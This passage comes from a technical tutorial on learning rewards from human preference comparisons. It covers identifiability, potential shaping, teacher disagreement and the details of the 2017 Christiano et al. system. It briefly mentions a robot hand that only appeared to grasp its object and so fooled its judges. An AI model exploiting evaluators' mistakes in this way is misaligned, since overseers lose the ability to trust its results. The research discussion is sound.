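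The simulated teacher in the robot experiments knew how the rest of each recorded trajectory had gone and gave 50 answers per pair. The experiments show that the method works when forecasts are good and answers are plentiful, but not whether people forecast that way.

### Rewards that depend on what came before

Regret and SP3O both keep the second claim, that a segment's score is a sum over steps, but they change what gets added. Some judgements cannot be split into a separate score for each step. A vacuum wastes time when it passes over a clean patch of floor, but if dust is too fine to see on camera, only the earlier part of the clip shows whether the patch is clean. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, so a reward for cleaning that floor is Markovian only if the state includes a record of where the vacuum has been.

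Christiano and colleagues made a small allowance for this. Their Atari reward model took the last four observations as input, and they noted that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could handle rewards that depend on the whole sequence. The later Preference Transformer of Kim and co-workers (2023) computes each step's reward from the history up to that point. It also learns how much weight to give each step, so it relaxes the claim about timing as well. Early and co-workers (2022) used networks with memory to learn history-dependent rewards from labels on whole trajectories.

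When a reward model uses history, the policy trained on it must also be able to see or remember the relevant history. Otherwise, the agent will receive different rewards for what looks to it like the same action in the same place, and it cannot learn to tell the cases apart.

### Teachers who disagree, and teachers trained to agree

The fifth claim, that all teachers share a single reward, fails, and more data does not correct the resulting error. Suppose two thirds of teachers mildly prefer clip A, with a reward gap of 1, and one third strongly prefer clip B, with a gap of 5. The first group picks A with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.007, so about 49 per cent of all answers favour A. A reward model fitted to the pooled answers rates the clips almost equally, with a gap of 0.04 in favour of B, whereas the average of the teachers' actual gaps favours B by 1. Strong preferences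 get too little weight because the probability of choosing B cannot exceed 1, however strongly a teacher prefers it.

Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often did somewhat worse than synthetic ones, and suspected that this was partly because contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with one another. Knox and colleagues pooled many people's preferences, a method they call convenient but flawed. They point out that a reward fitted to the wrong group's interests could harm people whom that group overlooks. Everyone in their experiment had learned the same dollar prices, which removed most of the disagreement in advance.

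Noisy answers are also hard to identify when nobody knows the reward beforehand, as in an ordinary application. Removing participants who preferred hitting a sheep was reasonable because the researchers had set the penalty for it themselves. Without a known reward, a surprising answer may come from a careless teacher or from one who wants something unusual. A cap on the influence of any single answer, like the one in the 2017 system, limits the damage from careless answers but also gives less weight to sincere, unusual ones.

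Another approach is to influence how people judge clips instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes designing people's training and the interface they use so that their preferences fit whichever model the algorithm assumes. It considers three models: summed reward, regret, and one based on how much a segment changes the expected return. There are practical reasons to steer people towards summed reward, since fitting a reward is simpler under that model and much existing research relies on it.

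The instructions given to contractors in 2017 were an informal version of the same idea. Telling people how to answer can make their answers much easier to interpret, without necessarily changing what they want. But it can also discard useful knowledge if, for example, a contractor sees that a robot is about to walk off a cliff and follows instructions to ignore it. The reward model could have used that information.

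### Telling mistakes apart from wants

Every model above fixes in advance how teachers turn a reward into answers. Paul Christiano argued in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that we cannot count on more data to show which model is right and so reveal the reward. He imagined having a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation, and unlimited computing power, and asked how to find out what that person wants. Even this easy version of the problem has no obvious solution. People make mistakes, so an algorithm meant to do better than they do needs an account of which actions are mistakes, and the record does not contain one.

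Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the argument precise. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. For example, a person who always does the best thing according to one reward acts just like a person who always does the worst thing according to the opposite reward. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd pairs, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, are about as simple as any sensible one.

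The perverse teacher is easy to construct for comparisons. In Jeon and colleagues' general formula, reversing the sign of the reliability $\beta$ and of every reward leaves every probability unchanged. A teacher who picks the dock clip 73 per cent of the time may therefore like the dock and usually say so, or dislike it and usually say the opposite.

A teacher who judges clips by regret under a reward $r$ gives the same answers as a teacher who judges by summed reward and whose reward is the advantage $A^*$. Knox and colleagues could tell the two models apart only because they had taught the participants a known reward. If the reward is unknown and the reward model is flexible enough to represent either function, we cannot tell from the answers alone which teacher gave them. The difference matters when the environment changes, for example when somebody moves the dock.

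Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that researchers have to add assumptions about people that do not come from observing their behaviour. Some of these assumptions are reasonable. For example, there are good reasons to believe that contractors don't systematically pick the worse clip, since they understood the question and were paid to answer it, even though these reasons are not in the data. Researchers can also measure errors on tasks where the reward is known, as the delivery study did, and apply the results to tasks where it isn't. This assumes that people err in similar ways on both, which is most doubtful for tasks much harder than the ones used for measuring.

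Another reply is that the learned function only has to predict people's choices, whether it represents a reward, an advantage or a mixture of the two. That is enough for the stated aim of Christiano and colleagues, which was an agent that produces trajectories people prefer. The argument from irrationality then has little force as long as people's choices are a good guide to what they want. It still applies when the judges are systematically wrong, as with a robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object, because a model that predicts their choices perfectly will also predict their mistakes.

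## What comparisons leave undetermined about the reward

Even if teachers answered unlimited comparisons exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, their answers could still fail to single out one reward, because different rewards can predict the same answers. Econometricians call this problem partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of one kind narrows the candidates only to a set. Ng and Russell's condition described such a set for a perfect demonstrator.

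*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes to a reward would leave the data unchanged, for several kinds of evidence including comparisons. It then checks whether those changes would affect a given use of the reward. For example, an agent in a fixed environment only needs a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, so a learned reward that is twice the true one works just as well.

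### Potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is called positive scaling. It multiplies every return by that number and so keeps the returns in order. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999, is less obvious. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for every state, with a potential of zero wherever the task has ended. Then replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

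$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. In the discounted sum of these terms over a segment of $n$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. On an infinite trajectory, $\gamma^n$ goes to zero, so the return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Since the policy doesn't affect the starting state, shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

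In the robot vacuum example, the reward is 1 for each step that begins at the dock, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 10 at the dock and 0 in the hall.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| hall to dock | 0 | 9 |
| dock to dock | 1 | 0 |
| dock to hall | 1 | −9 |
| hall to hall | 0 | 0 |

The original reward function rewards the vacuum for every step it spends docked. The shaped one adds a lump sum when the vacuum arrives at the dock and subtracts the same sum when it leaves. For a vacuum that starts in the hall, the two always give the same return. Under both, driving to the dock and staying has a return of 9, and docking for one step before leaving for good has a return of 0.9.

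If teachers judge by regret, the reward model learns the optimal advantage, which is also a shaped version of the true reward. Knox and colleagues show that shaping the true reward with each state's optimal value as the potential gives the optimal advantage.

### What each kind of evidence settles

The table summarises the results of Skalse and colleagues. They assume unlimited data, a known discount factor, and a person whose behaviour matches the model exactly. For the noisy cases, they also assume a known reliability $\beta$.

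| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Every reward with the same optimal actions |
| Demonstrations with logistic errors | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
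| Noiseless comparisons of segments | At least positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open |

For optimal demonstrations, a candidate reward $R'$ fits if there is some list of state values $\Psi$ with

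$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

where $S'$ is the random next state and the two sides are equal exactly when $a$ is an optimal action. In other words, the optimal actions must achieve the stated values, and all other actions must fall short by some amount, however large or small. This is why demonstrations could not show whether falling down the stairs costs the vacuum 100 or nothing. The all-zero reward no longer fits, but only because Skalse and colleagues assume a demonstrator who takes every optimal action some of the time. An action that never appears must then be worse than the ones that do.

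Noisy comparisons of segments settle far more, and the proof is short. Compare a one-step segment with an empty one, whose summed reward is zero. If $P$ is the probability that the teacher prefers the one-step segment, solving the choice formula for the reward gives

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, if teachers prefer a step to an empty clip 73.1 per cent of the time, that step has a reward of 1. Making this comparison for every possible step recovers the entire reward. Since teachers can't watch an empty clip, they can instead compare two clips that differ by one extra step. If $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, but this doesn't affect the policy. The proof's main weakness is that it needs clips of different lengths, while in practice the clips being compared are usually equally long. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect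 of such restrictions to future work.

Comparisons of whole trajectories give less information than comparisons of short clips. If the vacuum always starts in the hall, no comparison of whole trajectories can separate the two rewards in the first table, but one-step clips can. The original reward predicts that teachers prefer a step spent at the dock to a step spent in the hall 73 per cent of the time, while the shaped reward predicts an even split. Varying the starting point also helps. Staying docked from the start is worth 10 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one, while driving there from the hall is worth 9 under both, so the two rewards rank these trajectories in opposite orders. If the vacuum can start in either place, whole-trajectory comparisons fail to detect shaping only when both places have the same potential, and such shaping only adds a constant to every step.

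### Why perfect answers tell less

Noisy comparisons from a logistic teacher reveal more than noiseless ones because the teacher's error rate shows how far apart two options are in reward. A teacher who never errs gives the same answer whether one option is slightly or vastly better.

Even an unlimited number of perfect rankings can leave undetermined which action is best when outcomes are random. Suppose three whole trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 3 under one reward and 0, 1 and 1.5 under another. A perfect teacher ranks them identically under both. Now let the agent choose between an action that always produces the middle trajectory and a gamble that produces the lowest or the highest with equal probability. The gamble has an expected return of 1.5 under the first reward, so the agent should take it. Under the second reward its expected return is only 0.75, so the agent should choose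 the certain return of 1.

A noisy teacher's answers can distinguish a reward that gives the three trajectories returns of 0, 1 and 3 from one that gives them 0, 1 and 1.5. Under both rewards, the teacher picks the middle trajectory over the lowest 73 per cent of the time. But the teacher picks the highest over the middle 88 per cent of the time under the first reward, and only 62 per cent of the time under the second. Asking about each pair many times and counting the answers is enough to tell the rewards apart. Recording only which trajectory won the majority of those answers would lose this information.

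The problem can arise even without randomness. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can finish by a shortcut, which takes one step with a large penalty, or by a detour, which takes two steps with smaller penalties. If the shortcut's penalty is 10, the detour is better when each of its steps has a penalty of 4, but worse when each has a penalty of 6. Perfect comparisons of one-step clips give the same results in both cases, because each detour step has a smaller penalty than the shortcut. Comparing longer clips would distinguish these two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar example for any fixed clip length.

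The ordering of trajectories constrains the reward more in some environments than in others, and Skalse and colleagues give an example at each extreme. In one, an agent takes a single rewarded step and then gets zero forever, so any positive reward for that step produces the same ordering. In the other, an agent can repeat either of two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the better action once gives the same discounted return as taking the other twice. A perfect teacher would call this a tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale undetermined. Few real tasks are likely to contain such convenient ties.

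Teachers could also compare gambles over trajectories, although a gamble is harder to show on a screen than a clip. If a teacher is indifferent between the middle of three trajectories and a gamble that gives the highest with probability one-third and the lowest otherwise, the gap in total reward from lowest to highest must be three times the gap from lowest to middle. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. Skalse and colleagues show that such answers determine the reward except for a positive scaling factor, the shaping that comparisons of whole trajectories never determine, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

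Inferring the sizes of reward gaps from teachers' error rates requires knowing how the error rate depends on the gap. To choose between the middle trajectory and an even chance of the lowest or highest, the agent only needs to know which of the two gaps is larger, and comparisons reveal this under any noise that makes larger gaps easier to judge. At other odds, the choice depends on the ratio of the gaps. Suppose teachers pick the middle over the lowest 73.1 per cent of the time and the highest over the middle 94 per cent of the time. The plain logistic formula gives gaps of 1.0 and 2.8, so the gamble is worth taking when the chance of the highest trajectory exceeds 27 per cent. If a tenth of the answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same percentages give gaps of 1.1 and 4.5, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for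 noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

### Adding a constant to every step

Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. The wrong constant can stop an agent from finishing its task or reverse its preference between routes to the goal. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and the task ends when it reaches the goal. It prefers a three-step route (total reward −3) to a ten-step route (−10). If 2 is added to the reward for every step, it prefers the ten-step route (10 against 3).

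In a task without an end, the same change adds $2/(1-\gamma)$ to every return, which is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the order of the returns stays the same. The order also stays the same if every episode lasts the same number of steps. Potential shaping explains why endings matter. Adding a constant $c$ to every step of an endless task is equivalent to giving every state the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$. Where a task can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, so proper shaping adds $c$ on each ordinary step and $c/(1-\gamma)$ on the last one. This final amount equals the discounted total the agent would have received from the constant by continuing forever. If the last step adds only $c$, a positive constant discourages finishing and a negative one encourages it.

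This is why the summed-reward model needed a correction in the grid worlds of Knox and colleagues. One correction is to include clips that run past the end of a task, where the reward is fixed at zero. Two clips of equal length can then contain different numbers of steps before the end, so a constant added to the reward at those steps no longer cancels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes another correction, which adds 50 pairs of clips with computed labels to each set of human preferences. Computing those labels requires already knowing the reward, or at least how finishing the task compares with continuing, so the designer supplies the missing information. The 2017 system avoided the issue by removing episode endings.

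A teacher who judges by regret would supply the missing information. The best action in any state has zero regret, which fixes the reward level that comparisons of summed rewards leave undetermined. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify a reward with the right optimal policies, even if the answers are noiseless. Because regret doesn't depend on luck, the teacher's ranking also shows whether the gamble above is worth taking.

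The proof also covers an unknown discount factor. Comparisons of one-step clips by summed reward contain no information about it, because all the reward in a clip arrives at the same time, so someone has to supply the discount factor separately. The optimal choice can depend on its value. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps should wait if $\gamma$ is 0.9, since the later reward is then worth 1.62, but not if $\gamma$ is 0.6, when it is worth 0.72.

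### Using the reward in a changed environment

If the environment stays fixed, much ambiguity in the reward is harmless. Scaling the reward or adding potential shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, which matters because practical learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy. Optimal demonstrations determine which policies are optimal but not how the rest compare, so an imperfect agent might choose badly among the rest. Noiseless comparisons of segments can fail to determine even which policies are optimal.

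The problem is worse when the environment changes, which is when inferring a reward was supposed to help. Suppose a robot vacuum's command "drive to the dock" succeeds 90 per cent of the time and sends it down the stairs otherwise. If the true reward is 10 for reaching the dock and −10 for falling, the command earns 8 on average. A reward of 0 for the dock and 80 for the stairs also averages 8. Because action values depend only on the average, both rewards lead to the same action values, optimal policy and demonstrations. If someone then replaces the carpet with polished wood and the vacuum falls half the time, the command is worth 0 on average under the true reward and 40 under the other.

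Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible next states $s'$ while preserving the average. They prove that redistribution can give actions any combination of average rewards in the new environment while keeping the true averages in the old one, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed. For the vacuum, finding such a reward means solving two linear equations, one for each floor, in the two unknown rewards. Any evidence that depends on the reward only through action values therefore gives no guarantee in the new environment.

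This affects demonstrations and comparisons by regret, neither of which reflects luck. Comparisons by summed reward determine more, because the teacher sees where the vacuum lands and can prefer the clip in which it docks. But they cannot determine the reward of steps that were impossible during training. If the vacuum learned in a bungalow, no clip showed a staircase, so the learned reward for falling down one depends entirely on how the network generalises.

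The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute, and Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity disappears. A learned reward of this kind can still fail in a new environment. Suppose a reward model has learned the vacuum's advantage as a function of state and command, with 0 for the command "go to the dock" and −0.9 for "go to the hall". Then a faulty repair swaps the two commands. An agent that maximises this reward keeps giving the command "go to the dock" and stays in the hall. If the model had attached the same numbers to arriving at the dock and arriving in the hall, the agent would have learned to use the other command. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment only if the reward depends on the state that the agent actually enters.

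Evidence from more than one environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues studied demonstrators with logistic errors and rewards that depend on state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for the value of each state. They prove that a second set of demonstrations, under sufficiently different dynamics or in some cases just a different discount factor, determines the reward up to a constant. Watching a demonstrator use the vacuum before and after the swap would be enough. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest using several environments for other kinds of evidence too,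 because different kinds of evidence from a single environment mostly leave the same ambiguity.

### Acting on a set of candidate rewards

When no further evidence is available, most methods use whichever reward training happens to produce among those that fit the comparisons. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is unjustified and comes with no estimate of the possible damage. They also criticise Skalse and colleagues' framework for giving only a yes-or-no answer, because a set of candidate rewards can fail its equivalence test even when they differ only trivially.

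An alternative to picking one reward that fits the evidence is to keep them all and choose the output whose worst-case error across them is smallest. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and between 1 and 3. The expected return of an even gamble between the first and third, minus the return of the second, is then between −0.5 and 0.5. The cautious estimate of this difference is the midpoint, 0, which is wrong by at most 0.5, while an estimate from an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by 1. The smallest achievable worst-case error also measures how uninformative the evidence is for the purpose at hand.

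Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one policy is than another from demonstrations and noiseless comparisons. They tested it on a simulated road with three kinds of object, whose true values to a person were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Six pieces of evidence left the difference between two policies anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could have given an estimate that was wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so the evidence did not establish which policy was better, and a single fitted reward would not have shown this. The experiment had only three unknown numbers and used exact policies and dynamics, so it illustrates the idea without showing that it would work for a neural network trained on video.

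The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set of candidates. Rob-ReL treats each comparison as a strict constraint, so one mistake by the teacher can exclude the true reward and void the guarantee. This is an example of misspecification, where the assumed model of the person is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse misspecification when the reward is inferred from demonstrations. They argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so we need to know whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. They cite experiments by Chan and co-workers (2021) in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

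The harm from misinterpreting comparisons depends on whether the resulting error matters for the task. For example, if people compare trajectories by regret but the model assumes they compare summed reward, the learned reward differs from the true reward only by shaping. This is harmless in an endless task with fixed dynamics, but it can do damage where the task can end or the commands can change.

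## The 2017 algorithm, step by step

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 keeps one policy and only one estimate of the reward at a time. It trains the policy on that estimate even if many other rewards fit a person's comparisons equally well. Later comparisons can still correct a bad estimate, because the person keeps comparing clips of the agent's recent behaviour while the agent trains.

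### Three processes at once

Three processes share the work:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The reward model gives every step a predicted reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of these rewards.
2. A selection program cuts pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
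3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the usable answers, meaning all except "can't tell".

These processes run in parallel, without waiting for one another, because people answer slowly and agents need a great deal of experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience while learning to do a backflip, and the person teaching it spent less than an hour answering questions. The drawback of running in parallel is that each process works with slightly outdated data. A clip may show behavior that the policy no longer produces, and the policy may be training on a reward model that hasn't yet been trained on the last few answers.

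*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning how to achieve it. This separation makes the reward model easy to reuse. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced an open implementation with a reward model that plugs into any agent, three ready-made learning algorithms and a web page for labelling. Excluding the agents, it has under 1,000 lines of code.

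Written as instructions, the procedure is:

1. Give the policy and the reward model random weights.
2. Run the untrained policy, cut clips from its trajectories and collect a first batch of answers.
3. For Atari games, fit the reward model to this batch for 200 passes before the policy learns anything.
4. Until the run ends, do the following in parallel:
   - Run the policy for a few steps, compute a normalised reward for each step and update the policy.
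   - Whenever a question is due, draw candidate pairs of clips from recent trajectories, show the person a pair on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees, and store the answer if it is usable.
   - Go through the stored answers repeatedly, changing the reward model's weights to make the answers more probable.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran the steps of a similar loop one at a time. They trained the policy for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model, collected answers, refitted the reward model, and repeated this 500 times. With human teachers, answers arrived only about every six hours, or every twelve rounds. On most games these agents still did about as well as agents whose synthetic teacher answered after every round, so the processes don't seem to need tight coupling.

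The robots and the games needed different settings:

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training | TRPO, discount factor 0.995 | A2C, discount factor 0.99 |
| Input to the reward model | Observation and action | Last four screens, 84×84 pixels each |
| Reward network | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers, then 64 units |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) |
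| Labels from the untrained policy | 25 per cent of the total | 500 |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 1 | 0.05 |

### From one answer to a change in the policy

Suppose an agent is learning Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A contractor, who has played the game for five minutes as instructed, watches two clips. In the left clip the ball gets past the opponent, and in the right clip the players only exchange a shot. The contractor presses the left arrow key, and the system stores both clips with the answer.

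Suppose the reward model's predictions sum to 0.2 for the left clip and 0.6 for the right. Allowing for random answers, the model gives the human's choice of the left clip a probability of 0.41. The gradient of the loss with respect to each step's predicted reward has a magnitude of about 0.53, and training raises the predicted rewards in the left clip and lowers those in the right. After many such answers, the model predicts a higher reward for frames where the ball passes the opponent than for other frames.

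Later, in a rally that nobody will watch, the agent moves its paddle up and the ball slips past the opponent four steps afterwards. The reward model gives that last step 0.15 and the earlier ones 0. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a critic alongside the policy, a network that estimates the return still to come. Every five steps, it compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$A = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \gamma^4 r_5 + \gamma^5 V(o_6) - V(o_1).$$

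If the critic's estimate was 0.20 before these steps and 0.10 after them, then $A = 0.144 + 0.095 - 0.20 = 0.039$, so the steps went slightly better than expected. The algorithm changes the policy's weights in the direction $A\,\nabla \ln \pi(a_1 \mid o_1)$, which makes moving the paddle up a little more probable in similar positions. It also raises the critic's estimate for those positions, and credit gradually reaches moves made much earlier in the rally through the critic. The next clips will come from the updated policy.

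### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Once the reward model has supplied the rewards, any reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle train the policy. But the rewards change as the reward model learns, so the same action may have a reward of 0.1 now and −0.05 after another hundred answers. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly as in the Pong example, because researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards. These methods learn from fresh trajectories and then discard them, so outdated rewards soon drop out of training.

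Policy gradients were a sensible precaution but not a requirement. The main alternative at the time was DQN, which learns action values and replays old experience. Ibarz and colleagues made it work by storing the experience without its rewards and recomputing them with the current reward model at every replay. They report comparable success with the two kinds of algorithm, although each did much better on some games.

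For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. They kept settings that worked well with ordinary rewards and adjusted only the entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably. TRPO normally explores enough because the limit on each update stops the policy from abandoning actions too quickly. But when the reward changes during training, the policy may gradually give up an action because of an early mistake in the reward model, and the agent may no longer try that action by the time better labels raise its reward.

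The bonus was 0.01 times the policy's entropy for all robots except the swimmer, for which the multiplier was 0.001. A policy that picks two actions equally often has an entropy of 0.69, and one that picks the first action 99 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.06. With the 0.01 multiplier, that difference changes the bonus by about 0.006 per step. The rewards had a standard deviation of 1, so a bonus of this size mainly matters where the predicted rewards of two actions are almost equal.

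The scale of the rewards affects training because the entropy bonus and learning rate are fixed. If all rewards were ten times larger, the entropy bonus would count for a tenth as much. The system therefore shifts and rescales the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.05 so they could keep the same learning rate and entropy bonus as with the games' real rewards. Setting the mean to zero also fixes the constant added to every reward, which comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine. This choice is arbitrary but harmless as long as the agent's task never ends.

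### When to ask

An untrained policy acts at random, so the first clips show robots twitching and paddles jittering. The reward model can still learn from these clips, and starting with them reduces the risk that the policy will learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model and never recover. For a robot task with 700 labels in total, the first batch contains 175. The example run in *rl-teacher*, OpenAI's released code, also starts with 175 comparisons. Training pauses until a person has answered them, and the program then requests another every few seconds.

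After the first batch, the rate of questions falls as training goes on:

$$\text{rate after } T \text{ frames} \;\propto\; \frac{c}{T + c},$$

with $c$ equal to 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. The rate has halved when $T = c$ and is down to a tenth when $T = 9c$. On a 50-million-step game run, a schedule of this shape places roughly 30 per cent of the later labels in the first tenth of the run and 3 or 4 per cent in the last tenth. Christiano and colleagues wanted an accurate reward model early on, but they also needed labels in reserve for situations that the agent would reach only after it had improved. With human teachers the schedule was approximate, because contractors worked at uneven rates. A similar schedule, called "hyperbolic", is the default in the open-source library documented in imitation's *Preference Comparisons*.

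Late in a run, new labels arrive slowly and old ones greatly outnumber them. A reward model trained on all of them equally would adapt very little to changes in the agent's behaviour. For Atari, the system therefore trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels. With 5,500 labels in total and the schedule above, this would discard all the labels on random play after about a third of the run. Later play may contain few examples of the crude mistakes those labels covered, so the reward model may stop giving such mistakes low rewards. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label instead.

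### The reward networks and their clips

The true rewards of the robot tasks are second-degree polynomials of the robot's measurements, so a much simpler function than a neural network could have represented them. Christiano and colleagues used a network because they wanted the same method to work for behaviour such as a backflip, for which they had no reward formula. The network has two layers of 64 units, which is small even by 2017 standards.

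For Atari, the reward model takes the pixels of four successive screens as input, because one still image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The input doesn't include the agent's action, and Ibarz and colleagues found that adding it did not help. Four convolutional layers slide small filters across their input, and each filter responds to a local pattern wherever it appears. Each layer has 16 filters, with widths of 7, 5, 3 and 3 pixels and strides of 3, 2, 1 and 1 in successive layers. A layer of 64 units then combines the results into a single number, the reward.

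To limit the human time needed, Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame.

### Keeping the reward model from memorising

Without padding at the edges of the image, the Atari reward network has about 65,000 weights, and it learns from at most 3,000 labels. Training used about one label for every ten steps of play, so it went through a full buffer every 30,000 steps, well over a thousand times in a run. With so few labels repeated so often, a network of this size can memorise which clips won without learning what made them better.

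To detect this, Christiano and colleagues set aside a fraction $1/e$ of the answers, about 37 per cent, and never fitted the network to them. They also added a penalty to the loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where the $w_i$ are the network's weights. A larger $\lambda$ forces the weights to be smaller and makes it harder for the network to fit the peculiarities of single clips. Nobody has to choose $\lambda$ by hand, because the system adjusts it to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. If the training loss is 0.30 and the held-out loss is 0.50, the ratio is 1.67 and $\lambda$ goes up. If the held-out loss is 0.31, the ratio is 1.03 and $\lambda$ goes down, since a network that does equally well on both sets can probably afford to learn more detail. In the version of Ibarz and colleagues, $\lambda$ changes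 by a factor of 0.001 per learning step, so doubling it takes about 700 steps.

The Atari network also uses dropout and batch normalisation. Dropout switches off a random half of a layer's outputs during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Batch normalisation keeps the numbers passing between layers on a similar scale.

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still produce a reward that a policy cannot learn from. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes a couple of months of failed runs caused by mistakes in normalising the rewards and pixels. The reward model's accuracy on comparisons looked fine throughout. Rahtz later noticed that dropout was switching off different units for the two clips in a pair. Fixing the dropout left the accuracy unchanged, but policy training then failed completely.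 Comparisons test only the difference between two clips' total rewards, whereas policy training depends on the size and timing of each reward.

### Hiding the score

Atari games print the score on the screen, which can reveal the goal to an agent even when it no longer receives the reward. A reward model that sees four successive screens could learn to give a high reward whenever the digits change, and it would predict a synthetic teacher's answers very well without recognising anything that happens in the game. To show that an agent can learn from comparisons alone, Christiano and colleagues therefore covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, where points accumulate in proportion to speed.

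The end of an episode also gives away information, though less obviously. In the standard version of the Hopper task, the episode ends when the robot falls over. Adding a constant to every step's reward can make an agent avoid or seek the end of an episode, so the robot could learn to stay upright even if no teacher had ever compared a fall with any other behavior.

Instead of ending the episode when a robot fell, Christiano and colleagues let it continue and included a penalty in the true reward. The agent never received this penalty directly and had to learn about it from the answers to the comparisons. Atari games still restarted after the last life, but the agent got no signal that anything had ended, so a whole run looked to it like one long game. For every game except Pong, the synthetic teacher counted a penalty where the game had ended. The imitation library likewise disallows episodes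 of varying length unless the user turns the check off.

This precaution can make a task harder. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues, who also removed the endings, found that their agents never learned to surface. Running out of air brought only a small penalty and a restart, and the agents gained more than they lost by using the time saved by not surfacing to shoot enemies.

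Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large torques from the robots' true reward, because people cannot see torque in a video. Removing it makes the comparison between human and synthetic teachers fairer, but it also shows that the method can teach only what is visible in the clips.

With these changes, a human teacher's answers are the agent's only guidance on what to do. A synthetic teacher passes on the true reward, but only through its answers. Some knowledge of the tasks remains in the learning algorithms' settings, which earlier researchers had found to work by training agents on ordinary rewards. Nobody could tune the settings this way for a wholly new task. Christiano and colleagues partly address this concern by using the same settings for new behaviours that had no reward function.

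### What was new

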